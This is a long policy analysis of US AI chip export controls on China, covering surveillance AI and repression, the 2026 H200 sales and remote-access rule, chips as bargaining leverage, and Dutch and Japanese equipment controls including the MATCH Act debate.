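The economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman tested whether surveillance AI works as political control in "AI-tocracy", published in the Quarterly Journal of Economics in 2023. They combined almost three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with records of local unrest drawn from news reports. They found that local authorities bought more face-recognition AI after unrest.

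It was harder to tell whether the purchases reduced later protest. Officials buy the technology where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison would mislead. The economists instead used the weather, which affects how many people protest but is outside officials' control. Weather that usually favours protest led to less unrest in places that had bought more of the technology.

Companies gained as well. They produced about 49 per cent more software products, including commercial ones, in the two years after winning a government face-recognition contract than before. So surveillance can advance a country's AI industry even if nobody in government cares about AGI.

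These results suggest that the technology helps the state prevent protest. But a drop in protest doesn't show that detentions or beatings increased, and records based on news reports may miss unrest that censors suppress. The study also doesn't directly test the effect of advanced chips. Its contracts end in 2019, so the effect it measures came from systems that predate the chip rules.

In a companion paper on exports, the four economists found that China had a particular advantage in selling surveillance AI abroad. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy it from China, especially in years of unrest, but they were not more likely to buy AI from the United States. If Washington wants to limit this trade, it has more reason to target camera and face-recognition companies than to restrict the chips that train chatbots.

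### Would fewer chips mean less repression?

Face recognition needs little compute by the standards of modern AI. ArcFace, a widely used method from 2019, commonly runs on a network that takes about 24 billion operations to process one face. Training costs roughly three times as much per image. If a developer trains on 42 million photographs, the size of one large research collection, and goes through them 20 times, the total is

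42 million × 20 × 72 billion ≈ 6 × 10¹⁹ operations

One H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak speed could train the face-recognition model in about two days. Training GPT-4 took about 330,000 times as much computation. Running a small version of the face-recognition model in a camera takes even less computation than training it. A camera chip that does four trillion 8-bit operations a second has a total processing performance of 32, while the lowest threshold in the October 2023 chip rule is 1,600.

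There is evidence that Chinese censors and police want large language models, which raise the demand for compute. In March 2025, TechCrunch reported on a leaked dataset of 133,000 examples meant to help a language model flag politically sensitive posts, including complaints about rural poverty and corrupt officials. In October 2025, OpenAI said it had banned accounts with apparent links to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for comparing Uyghurs' travel bookings with police records. The request shows interest in such a system but doesn't show that one was built.

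A language model could change censorship because it can detect euphemisms and use context that keyword filters miss, and it can do work that now takes many human readers. Running the model takes about two operations per weight for each token, a small piece of text or image. The table assumes a modest model with seven billion weights, 300 tokens for each post or video frame, and H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed.

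| Task | H100s needed |
|---|---|
| Train the face-recognition model above | 1, for about two days |
| Read a billion posts a day | About 120 |
| Examine one frame a second from a million cameras | About 11,000 |
| Do the same for 500 million cameras | About 5.3 million |

China could supply the chips for the first two tasks itself, even on the lowest estimate of Huawei's output. A much larger model would multiply the second figure by ten or more, but China could still manage that. The last task would need more chips than Harithas thought all of China would have at the end of 2025. A shortage of chips could therefore prevent the most ambitious kind of surveillance, in which a general model interprets everything in front of every camera.

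But the police can use small models to discard 99 per cent of the frames and send only the rest to the large one, which would cut the number of chips needed to about 53,000. So the controls may limit how thoroughly the state can interpret video, which matters, but they are unlikely to stop it from recognizing faces or censoring posts.

Better models would still make censorship more effective. If the controls slow Chinese developers down, the police, like the army, get a weaker model for a while. The benefit of the controls is probably smaller for censorship than for military use, because an ordinary open model may be good enough for sorting posts, which is easier than finding new software flaws.

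The Entity List is a more direct test of whether controls reduce repression, since it targets the surveillance companies. Hikvision's revenue grew from about 58 billion yuan in 2019 to 92 billion in 2024. It might have grown faster if the company hadn't been put on the list, but Hikvision clearly found other suppliers. SenseTime raised money on the Hong Kong stock exchange in December 2021. The Financial Times reported in 2023 that SenseTime had used subsidiaries to buy restricted parts and that iFlytek had rented access to Nvidia chips. iFlytek later promoted a language model trained on Huawei hardware. Megvii did worse and gave up its plan to go public in Shanghai in 2024, though American restrictions weren't its only problem.

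The listings changed how some organisations behaved. WorldECR (2019) reports that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reviewed a joint project with SenseTime within days, and the university ended its collaboration with iFlytek a few months later. According to AP, Nvidia and Intel kept working with the big surveillance companies until sanctions were imposed. In December 2024, the Financial Times reported that Hikvision had withdrawn from contracts run by five Xinjiang subsidiaries that BIS had listed the year before. Hikvision's withdrawal is the best sign that listings can deter a company, but it doesn't show that people in Xinjiang were watched any less, because another company could take over the equipment.

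### What refusing to help requires

The second claim survives most of these objections, because it doesn't depend on results. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave a well-known example in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons, is offered a job developing them, and if he refuses, someone more enthusiastic will take it. Williams thought George could still have a reason to refuse, because he would be the one doing the work. Likewise, an American company can have a reason not to sell chips to the Xinjiang police even if Huawei would supply them the next day.

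This reason applies only if the seller contributes to the abuse and knows it or has good reason to suspect it. A company that sells to Urumqi's computing centre after 2020 has had warning, but one that sells to a hospital in Shanghai usually hasn't, even if some other Chinese buyer works for the police. The principle also has to apply consistently. If it is wrong to sell American chips to a surveillance centre, it is also wrong to sell it American databases and maintenance contracts, or to sell chips to police in other countries who use them for the same purpose.

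Refusing complicity therefore doesn't require the United States to keep China's AI industry behind, or to stop every Chinese company from buying advanced chips. Supporters of a country-wide control can reply that sellers often can't tell where chips will end up, and diversion makes this a serious problem. But then the argument depends on how likely a given chip is to be used for repression, which is much less likely for most commercial buyers than for a police contractor. Banning sales to all of them also harms people who have done nothing wrong, which a narrower refusal avoids.

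General-purpose models make this distinction harder to draw. Suppose a Chinese company trains a language model on American chips for ordinary customers and publishes the weights, and a police bureau downloads it to sort political posts. The chip's maker has contributed to the censorship, but only through independent decisions by the company and the police. The police could also download an American open model, so a principle strict enough to forbid the chip sale would probably forbid publishing the American model too. Few defenders of the controls want to go that far on human-rights grounds. The case is different if the buyer is building a model for the police or renting computing time to them.

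If China is mainly applying AI, the human-rights reason becomes stronger in one respect, because surveillance is an application and public administration is one of the fields in the AI Plus plan. A government that wants AI everywhere by 2030 will probably want its police to use more of it. But because the concern is what the police buy and from whom, it supports restrictions on named companies, police bureaus and the computing centres that serve them, including restrictions on ordinary parts that the chip rules don't cover. It gives much less support to limits on frontier chips for the whole country, except to the extent that those limits prevent general models from being used to monitor every camera at once.

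## Does economic leverage argue for controls or for sales?

American officials have used economic leverage to justify both stopping chip sales to China and resuming them. The phrase covers at least four aims: slowing China's growth, protecting the lead of American companies, keeping Chinese companies dependent on American chips, and holding something to trade for concessions. None of these aims depends on China racing toward AGI. But some require Washington to withhold chips and others require it to sell them, so a government that pursues all four at once will undermine some of them.

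### Four economic aims

If the goal is to slow China's growth, that argues for denying it chips, but hardly any American official admits to having that goal. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in 2023 that it had tried not to "unduly interfere with commercial trade", and Janet Yellen, then Treasury Secretary, said the same year that American security measures weren't designed to hold back China's modernisation. Beijing doesn't accept this. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) quotes the commerce ministry's complaint that Washington has abused export controls and interfered in normal trade.

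The second aim, protecting the lead of American companies, divides those companies. Developers such as Anthropic gain when their Chinese rivals are short of chips, while chip designers lose customers. The American chipmakers' trade association told BIS that the industry makes more than 80 per cent of its sales overseas and that these sales pay for the research that keeps the United States ahead (SIA, 2024).

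That argument is weaker while chips are scarce, because Nvidia can sell the chips it doesn't sell to China to someone else. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November 2026 rule on remote access might cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue the next year. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, replied that the company had enough backlogged orders that the rule wouldn't affect total revenue, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). If she is right, Nvidia doesn't need revenue from China to fund its research now, though it might if demand elsewhere fell.

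The third aim, making China dependent on American technology, calls for sales. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave this reason for resuming H20 sales in July 2025, when he spoke of getting Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack", meaning American chips and the software and models that run on them. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) reports that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had persuaded President Trump with a similar argument, that America was better off if China depended on American chips than if China had none. It describes David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, as the leader of the same camp, which saw the controls as largely ineffective and as lost income. Huang still held this view in April 2026, when he called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after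 Huang's exit* (2026)).

The fourth aim, having something to trade, requires a restriction first and a willingness to lift it later.

| Aim | Policy it calls for | Who argues for it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow China's growth | Denial | Few officials openly; Beijing attributes it to Washington | Weak justification without a security threat |
| Protect American companies' lead | Denial for AI developers, sales for chip designers | Anthropic on one side, SIA and Nvidia on the other | The companies' interests conflict |
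| Keep China dependent | Steady sales | Lutnick, Huang, Sacks | Beijing can refuse to buy |
| Hold something to trade | Denial, then sales in return for concessions | Trade negotiators | Casts doubt on the security reasons |

Former officials from Trump's first administration opposed the sales in a letter to Lutnick, calling the return of Nvidia's H20 chip to China a "strategic misstep" that endangered the American lead. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that Biden's restrictions on chips and Trump's bargaining with them both rested on the mistaken assumption that advanced chips are a lasting chokepoint in AI development.

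### The H200 sales

Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The January 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security sets a ceiling of 21,000 on total processing performance and requires memory bandwidth to be below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can read data from the memory beside the processor, and the H200's is 4,800 gigabytes a second.

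The rule also caps shipments of a chip to China and Macau at 50 per cent of the number shipped to customers in the United States. The exporter must show that the sales won't delay any American order or take factory capacity from chips meant for American customers. An independent American laboratory must test samples before export.

These conditions suit protecting American AI companies but are much less suited to keeping China dependent on American chips, because customers who can buy only what Americans leave over have good reason to look for another supplier.

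The government also charges a 25 per cent tariff on eligible chips that enter the United States on their way to China. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the chips must come to the United States for testing. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which probably explains why the government collects the money when the chips arrive. The tariff raises revenue, but if Nvidia passes it on to buyers, American chips become more expensive relative to Huawei's.

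The US approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. But the buyers also needed permission from Beijing, which gave very little. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August. The US was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of those had to stay outside the mainland.

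By November, several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, while about 600,000 sat in Hong Kong waiting for import approval, according to unnamed sources in a Reuters report carried by CNA as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. The chips may be in Hong Kong partly because American and Chinese rules treat it differently. The January rule still presumes denial when a Chinese company wants the chips delivered to another country, but Morrison Foerster notes that American export law counts Hong Kong as part of China. Beijing's import controls treat Hong Kong as outside the mainland.

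On 17 November 2026, Kress said that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products to China in the quarter to 25 October and was no longer shipping them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) points out that the $2.4 billion covers the whole Hopper generation of chips, including the H200. That figure is also hard to reconcile with the stockpile of 600,000 chips. Judging by the prices CNA gives, a server with eight H200s cost roughly $300,000 in China in late 2025, so the stockpile would be worth something like $20 billion. Either Nvidia had sold most of the chips in earlier quarters or it hadn't yet counted them as sold.

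Kress gave no reason for the halt and didn't say whether it was permanent. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that the halt came a day after the new American rule, though that rule mainly concerned chips outside China. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at CSET, told TechCrunch that China had largely refused the H200s even before Nvidia stopped selling them. So Nvidia had delivered far fewer chips than Washington allowed, but it isn't clear which government's policy ended the sales.

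### What the sales show about dependence

Selling chips could give the United States two kinds of power over China. The first comes from software. Developers who write programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, have to rewrite and test much of that work if they move to Huawei's chips. As long as they stay with Nvidia, Huawei earns less and learns less from demanding customers. The second is the power to threaten to cut supply.

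These benefits pull against each other, because customers who believe the threat will prepare for it. A buyer who weighs only price and performance should choose American chips if

g > q × s

where g is their advantage over Chinese ones, q is the chance that supply stops while the buyer still needs more of them, and s is the loss if it does. Suppose the advantage is worth 20 and a stop would cost 100. The buyer should then accept up to a 20 per cent chance of a stop. After Washington's reversals over the H20 in 2025, a careful buyer might well put the chance higher.

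Chinese companies still want Nvidia's chips. CNA reports that an eight-chip H200 server cost over $900,000 on the unofficial market in October 2026, three times its price a year earlier. Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that the controls allow, with a combined list price above $35 billion. These orders may not be filled, and Beijing could block them too, but they suggest that Nvidia does have a hold on its Chinese customers.

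The Chinese government is the obstacle. Phenomenal World reports that Lutnick's remark about addiction angered Chinese officials, who then told developers to avoid the H20. "Addiction" was an especially bad word to use about China, where people remember Britain forcing the country to accept opium. But the Chinese government had already wanted its own chips for years, so it would probably have resisted more tactful American officials too.

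Beijing also limited what the H200s could be used for. According to a July report in The Information, summarised by CNA, officials told companies they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, and should prefer Chinese chips for inference. This is close to the worst result for Washington. The chips Beijing lets in go to training advanced models, which the November rule is meant to hinder, while everyday AI use, where dependence on American chips would spread most widely, runs on Chinese hardware.

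The H200 case gives fairly strong evidence that Washington can't create dependence just by allowing sales, but much weaker evidence about what a generous policy would achieve. The H200 was already an older chip, and its sales were capped, taxed and politically uncertain from the start, so a supporter of the dependence argument can reasonably say that the United States never properly tried it. A steady supply of better chips might have won more customers, but it would also have given Beijing even more reason to worry about Chinese companies relying on American chips.

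Renting chips to Chinese companies gives more power over them than selling does, because the owner can cut off a rented chip at once. Renting also seems to have been the larger business. Nvidia's licensed sales would come to $9.6 billion a year at that quarter's rate, while Jefferies expected the November rule to cost Nvidia at least four times as much. That forecast also covers the rule's other restrictions, so it overstates the value of Chinese rentals by an unknown amount. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China" (The Indian Express). His reaction suggests that renting had given the United States some of the leverage it hoped to gain from the H200, though the rentals also let Chinese companies train powerful models.

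### Chips as something to trade

China can withhold goods too. In December 2024 it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, which go into chips and weapons. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that the ban was widely seen as retaliation for new American chip controls. China added controls on seven rare earths in April 2025, after Trump announced his tariffs, and widened them that October.

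In July 2025 Lutnick said that renewed H20 sales to China were part of a deal on rare-earth magnets. He was thus claiming two benefits from the same sales, dependence and Chinese concessions. The trade truce that Trump and Xi Jinping reached in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October included a clearer exchange. The United States suspended for a year its new rule extending Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, and China suspended its October controls on rare earths. Export controls can therefore win concessions, though the Busan exchange involved a rule about blacklisted companies rather than a limit on chips.

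It is less clear what the United States got in return for allowing H200 sales. Trump announced them about five weeks after Busan, but the timing doesn't show that China conceded anything for them, and Beijing's reluctance to import the chips suggests that it wouldn't have conceded much. Beijing objected much more strongly to the November rule. It may value access to rented chips more than permission to import H200s, because Chinese companies can use rented chips without making the mainland's own data centres dependent on American supply.

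The 2026 summits hadn't settled the matter by late November. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the first two meetings produced a $30 billion framework for cutting tariffs, better communication about AI risks, and an extension of the truce to 10 January 2027. The remote-access rule took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. China's official account of that meeting mentioned neither chip controls nor rare earths, according to Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*.

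Two days before the meeting, China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures against the new rule. A week later it extended its suspension of the minerals ban instead. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* quotes the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, who thought Beijing should hold back on rare earths and negotiate with the friendlier part of the administration. But the extension lasts only until 27 January 2027, and China still bans the minerals for American military users. Rare-earth shipments also remained far below their level before the trade war. China still has leverage, so it would be premature to conclude that the United States can tighten chip controls without retaliation.

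American agencies don't seem to agree on what the controls are for. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which had defended the H200 sales, announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rule. The law firm WilmerHale takes this unusual wording as a sign of disagreement inside the government. Divided control makes bargaining harder, because Beijing can't be sure that a promise from one part of the administration binds the others.

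Chatham House gives three reasons why chips provide weak leverage in negotiations: smugglers get round the controls, developers find ways to use less compute, and countries gain more from spreading AI through their economies than from having the best model first. These reasons show that the value of the controls is likely to fall, but not that China would refuse to make concessions now to have them lifted. A negotiator whose leverage is shrinking should try to use it early. Chatham House's stronger objection to using the controls for bargaining is that Washington's changes of policy have left suppliers in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan unable to plan.

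Bargaining also undermines the security argument for controls. If a chip would make China's army much more dangerous, the United States shouldn't trade it for magnets or soybeans, and if it is willing to, other governments may doubt the danger. Washington could partly avoid this problem by keeping fixed limits on the most powerful chips and bargaining only over weaker ones, where it thinks the risk is small. It roughly did this when it allowed sales of the H200 but not the newer Blackwell chips.

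### If China mainly applies AI

A country that applies AI widely needs most of its chips for inference, and it needs more of them as more people and companies use AI. Memory bandwidth is especially important for this work. To produce one token of text for one user, a chip has to read all the weights that the model uses. If a model has 70 billion weights of one byte each, it must read 70 gigabytes per token:

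- H20: 4,000 gigabytes a second ÷ 70 ≈ 57 tokens a second
- H200: 4,800 gigabytes a second ÷ 70 ≈ 69 tokens a second

The H200 has more than six times the H20's total processing performance but is only about 20 per cent faster on this measure. When a chip serves many users together, it reads the weights once for all of them, so processing performance matters more and the H200's advantage grows. The comparison still shows why Chinese companies wanted the H20 even though it looks weak, and why the January rule limits bandwidth as well as processing performance.

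All four economic aims therefore matter more if China is focused on applying AI. Denying it chips would slow more of its economy, because factories and offices would need them as well as a few model developers. Selling it chips would bring in more money, and for longer. More companies would build their products on American hardware, and Beijing would have more to gain from a deal.

But inference is also the work that Chinese chips can do most easily, so denial does less damage than the demand for chips suggests. Beijing evidently thinks its own chips are good enough for much of this work, since it steers companies toward them. The companies seem less convinced, judging by the orders for three million Nvidia graphics cards. Denial hurts China most until its factories can fill this gap, so how quickly they can do so matters a great deal.

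If Beijing isn't trying to reach AGI first, one danger of selling it chips is also smaller. That favours selling chips suited to inference, if the military and human-rights risks are acceptable. It doesn't favour selling the H200 as clearly, because that chip is also good at training. In 2026 nearly the opposite happened, as Beijing admitted H200s for training and discouraged the use of American chips for inference.

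### Is slower growth a good enough reason?

Denying chips to a country focused on applications is harder to justify because it mostly affects ordinary business. A security control prevents a particular harm, such as a better missile, whereas slower growth hurts hospitals, shops and their customers, most of whom pose no threat.

The security benefit may also be small. Suppose AI would add half a percentage point a year to China's growth, and the controls took away a fifth of that. After ten years, China's economy would be about 1 per cent smaller than it would have been without them. If military spending kept its share of the economy, it would be 1 per cent smaller too, which would hardly change the balance of power. If AI instead added five points a year and the controls still took away a fifth, the economy would be about a tenth smaller, a serious strategic difference. So the case for slowing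 growth depends heavily on how transformative AI will be, even if China never races to AGI.

The other problem is that if it is right to withhold chips because they make China richer, it is right to withhold anything else that does. No American government has followed this principle, and Trump asked Xi in Shenzhen to buy more from American farmers.

BIS partly accepted the distinction between ordinary business and security when it exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest videos or products, from the November 2026 remote-access rule. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says these systems "do not pose the same national security threat", and names uses that do, including weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. National Law Review (2026) adds that the customer must use the computing power only for the recommender and that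 BIS requires a filing.

The exclusive-use condition matters because a chip that ranks videos could train a language model at other times. The condition also helps explain why the exemption covers only rented chips, since a data centre operator in a third country can monitor how a customer uses them.

The line between recommenders and more worrying systems is less clear than the rule suggests. In 2024, researchers at Meta described a recommender with 1.5 trillion weights and a design much like a language model's. The same year, Congress passed a law to force ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, partly because lawmakers feared that the app's recommendations could spread propaganda. BIS may still be right that a recommender is much less useful for hacking or weapons research than a general model.

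The exemption covers only a small part of what Beijing wants from AI. The AI Plus plan also includes AI agents, and the model behind an agent that writes a factory's software may be able to find flaws in other people's software. BIS could exempt such uses only if it could check what each customer asked the model to do, which would be much harder than confirming that a set of chips only ranks videos. Until someone finds a practical way to check, the controls will slow ordinary Chinese businesses as well as the uses BIS considers dangerous.

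## Why did allies join the controls?

To carry out most of these controls, the United States needs cooperation from the Netherlands and Japan on chipmaking equipment and from Taiwan and South Korea on processors and memory. No AI developer in those four places had much chance of reaching AGI first, so their governments' reasons for joining help test whether the case for the controls depends on a race to AGI.

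### What the allies make

According to CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls*, Washington needed the two countries to restrict machines that no American company makes, and to keep their companies from selling China the kinds of machines it could no longer buy from American companies.

Lithography machines belong to the first group. They project a chip's pattern onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive material, and shorter wavelengths print finer patterns. ASML's best machines use extreme ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and the company has never delivered one to China. Its next-best machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light of 193 nanometres and sharpen the image with a film of water between the lens and the wafer, a technique called immersion lithography. A factory can print finer patterns by exposing the same layer several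 times, though this is slower and spoils more chips. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that China's SMIC makes its 7-nanometre chips this way, on machines from ASML and its Japanese competitor Nikon.

Tokyo Electron matters mainly because it could take over part of American toolmakers' business in China if only they stopped selling there. It makes machines that coat wafers, deposit thin films and etch patterns into them, and it competes with Applied Materials and Lam Research in deposition and etching. An analysis on JD Supra, a site for law firms' articles, estimates that American controls alone might have set China's chip industry back by a decade, but that Dutch and Japanese help to China could have cut the delay to a couple of years.

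### How American law reaches foreign goods

Washington can also use the foreign direct product rule to act without its allies' consent. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the rule to particular combinations of product, destination and user. For example, because TSMC's factories in Taiwan use American machines, BIS can require a licence before TSMC ships an advanced chip to China, even if the chip has never been in the United States. A company that ignored the requirement could lose access to American machines, parts and software.

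BIS used a related rule on ASML. The rule normally exempts a foreign product if American parts make up only a small share of its value. In October 2023 BIS lowered that share to zero for some immersion machines headed for advanced Chinese factories, unless the exporting country controlled the machines itself. In September 2024 the Dutch government began requiring its own export licenses for the two models concerned, the 1970i and the 1980i, so ASML now applied to The Hague instead of Washington.

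In December 2024, BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment, including foreign machines that contain a chip made with American technology, as practically all of them do. It exempted 33 countries, among them the Netherlands and Japan but not South Korea or Taiwan. A government that writes its own controls can thus keep the power to decide on licences, which is a reason to join even if it doesn't share Washington's view of China.

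### The reasons the allies gave

The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, announced new controls on 8 March 2023 in a letter to parliament, the Dutch government's *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* (2023). She gave three aims:

- to keep Dutch goods out of undesirable uses, such as military deployment or weapons of mass destruction
- to prevent unwanted strategic dependence in the long term
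- to preserve Dutch technological leadership

Schreinemacher called the choice of machines "surgical". She limited the controls to the most advanced immersion lithography and some deposition equipment, to avoid disrupting trade in ordinary chip technology. She would have preferred to act through the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 countries coordinate export controls, but it decides by consensus, so Russia, as a member, could block new controls. She therefore relied on an EU regulation that lets member states add their own controls for public security or human rights.

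Her letter does not mention AI, AGI, a race or China. The leadership she wanted to preserve was in chipmaking equipment, a field where the Dutch lead. In a letter of December 2022, the Dutch government mentioned AI only when describing the American rules. In May 2025, the Dutch government's *Brief van de ministers van Economische Zaken, van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2025) did include AI in a list of things that need chips, between communications and food production.

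Japan announced controls on 23 kinds of equipment three weeks after the Dutch. Eleven are for deposition and four for lithography, and the rest are for cleaning, etching, heat treatment and inspection, according to IEA's *Export controls on items for the manufacturing of semiconductors*. The trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, said Japan wanted to meet its "responsibility as a technology holder" by preventing military use, Arab News reported. He denied having any particular country in mind. The controls apply to exports to all countries, but exporters don't need approval for each shipment to the United States and some other countries.

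Taiwan and South Korea had less to decide, because American law already covered much of what their companies make. Taiwan's economics ministry indicated in October 2022 that its chipmakers would follow the new American rules. In June 2025, Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its own list of restricted buyers, citing arms proliferation and national security. When BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, South Korea's trade ministry mainly addressed the effect on Korean companies, which it expected to be limited. Neither government presented its position as part of a race to AGI.

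This silence is weaker evidence than it looks. CSIS thinks the Dutch and Japanese governments probably left China out to reduce the risk of retaliation, and a government that won't name China can hardly say it is racing China. But they could have mentioned advanced AI without naming any country. They justified the controls to their own parliaments and companies without doing so, which suggests they didn't need to cite a race, whatever ministers said in private.

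### How much was American pressure?

The timing strongly suggests that the allies joined because of US influence. In November 2022, Schreinemacher told the newspaper NRC that the Netherlands wouldn't simply copy the American measures. Prime Minister Mark Rutte discussed the matter with President Biden at the White House in January 2023, and later that month the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reportedly reached a deal, which none of them published.

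On 14 February, six weeks before he announced the controls, Nishimura was still saying that Japan had made no decision, according to the trade ministry's transcript, *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (METI, 2023). A reporter had asked him why Japan should join an American strategy when many Japanese blamed a 1980s trade agreement with the United States for ruining their own chip industry. Nishimura talked about public investment in Japanese chipmaking, cooperation with like-minded countries, and peace and security, but did not defend the agreement.

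There is some evidence that the Dutch had concerns of their own. Their cabinet adopted the three aims on 18 December 2020, nearly two years before the first American chip rule, so the policy wasn't invented to justify the deal of January 2023. But the United States may still have influenced it. By then, Washington had been pressing the Dutch for about two years not to let ASML sell extreme ultraviolet machines to China. It also put SMIC on the Entity List the same day the cabinet adopted the aims, though that may be a coincidence.

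American pressure probably explains when the allies acted and why their control lists matched the American one so closely. Their stated reasons may still have been sincere. A government that already worried about military use would have been easier to persuade, especially if it had little to lose by agreeing.

### What cooperation cost

In 2023 the allies expected to lose little. In its *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023), ASML said it didn't expect the Dutch measures to have a material effect, and Nishimura likewise predicted a limited impact on Japanese companies. China's share of ASML's sales then rose steeply:

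| Year | China's share of ASML's machine sales | China's share of ASML's total net sales |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 14% | 14% |
| 2023 | 29% | 26% |
| 2024 | 41% | 36% |
| 2025 | 33% | 29% |
| 2026 (company forecast) | – | about 20% |

Sources give different figures for the same year because total sales include servicing and upgrades. For 2025, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) gives 29.1 per cent, while *ASML Aktie*, an article on a German investors' site, gives 33 per cent.

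ASML's sales in China more than tripled, from about €2.9 billion in 2022 to €10.2 billion in 2024. China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales also rose, from roughly a quarter in the year to March 2023 to more than 40 per cent in each of the next two years.

Chinese factories were buying equipment that the controls still allowed, partly because they feared it would be banned next. Some of this growth therefore came from purchases that would otherwise have been made later, which fits the decline in 2025 and 2026. ASML would presumably have sold more without the controls. But neither the Netherlands nor Japan had to justify a visible loss at home during the first two years, so their support in that period is weak evidence of how much they would give up.

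The controls hurt South Korean companies in a different way. Samsung and SK Hynix own large memory factories in China that need American equipment. In October 2023, BIS gave them open-ended permission to import it, then withdrew that permission at the end of 2025 and replaced it with licences they must renew every year.

### Repairs and the MATCH Act

The allies' biggest dispute with Washington concerns machines already in China. A lithography machine needs regular calibration, spare parts and software updates, and without them it gradually prints fewer usable chips. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that American law bars KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials from servicing equipment in advanced Chinese factories, while ASML and Tokyo Electron may still do so. American equipment makers consider this unfair, and supporters of the controls see a large gap in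 them.

Members of Congress introduced the MATCH Act, short for Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware, in April 2026 to close it. The House version would ban exports of immersion machines to anywhere in China. It would also restrict equipment, parts and repairs for SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, including at their older factories. The Commerce Department would have 150 days to persuade allies to adopt the same controls. If it failed, it would have to impose them on foreign companies through the foreign direct product rule. The Senate version would let the government extend the deadline by up to 90 days.

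The American sponsors do talk about leading in AI. Representative Bill Huizenga said that China was using American and allied equipment to modernize its military and pursue "global AI dominance", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026). Another sponsor, Maggie Goodlander, said that "America, not China, should lead the world in AI".

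Dutch ministers lobbied against the MATCH Act in Washington from at least June, and were doing so openly by November. Quell's *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026) reports that Trade Minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do any business in China. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) gives a figure of up to $9 billion for the sales at risk. Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said during a visit to Beijing that his government was trying to stop the bill from passing.

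In Arab News' *Dutch PM to discuss MATCH Act chipmaking export controls with Trump*, Prime Minister Rob Jetten warned that restricting ASML too much would "only spur innovation in China". ASML's finance chief made the same argument, which may be right even though the company has an interest in continuing to sell. In 2023, Schreinemacher had cited technological leadership as one of the aims of Dutch controls, whereas Jetten used ASML's strong position to argue against more of them.

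The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, accepted the aim of keeping advanced technology from endangering shared security. But he insisted that controls must be agreed among allies, not imposed on them, and claimed that Europe's controls had no leaks, according to Mediafax's *O lege americană privind exporturile către China provoacă tensiuni cu UE*. He and Congress can both be right about leaks, because Dutch law allows the repairs that Congress objects to.

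The bill wasn't yet law in early December 2026, but its chances had improved. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed agreed on 3 December to put it into the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Negotiators softened one part, so that ASML and Tokyo Electron would need American permission to service restricted machines rather than face an outright ban. This may save the companies a good deal of money, but it does little for the Dutch complaint about sovereignty, since American officials would still decide whether a Dutch company may service the machines it makes.

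### Would the allies stay?

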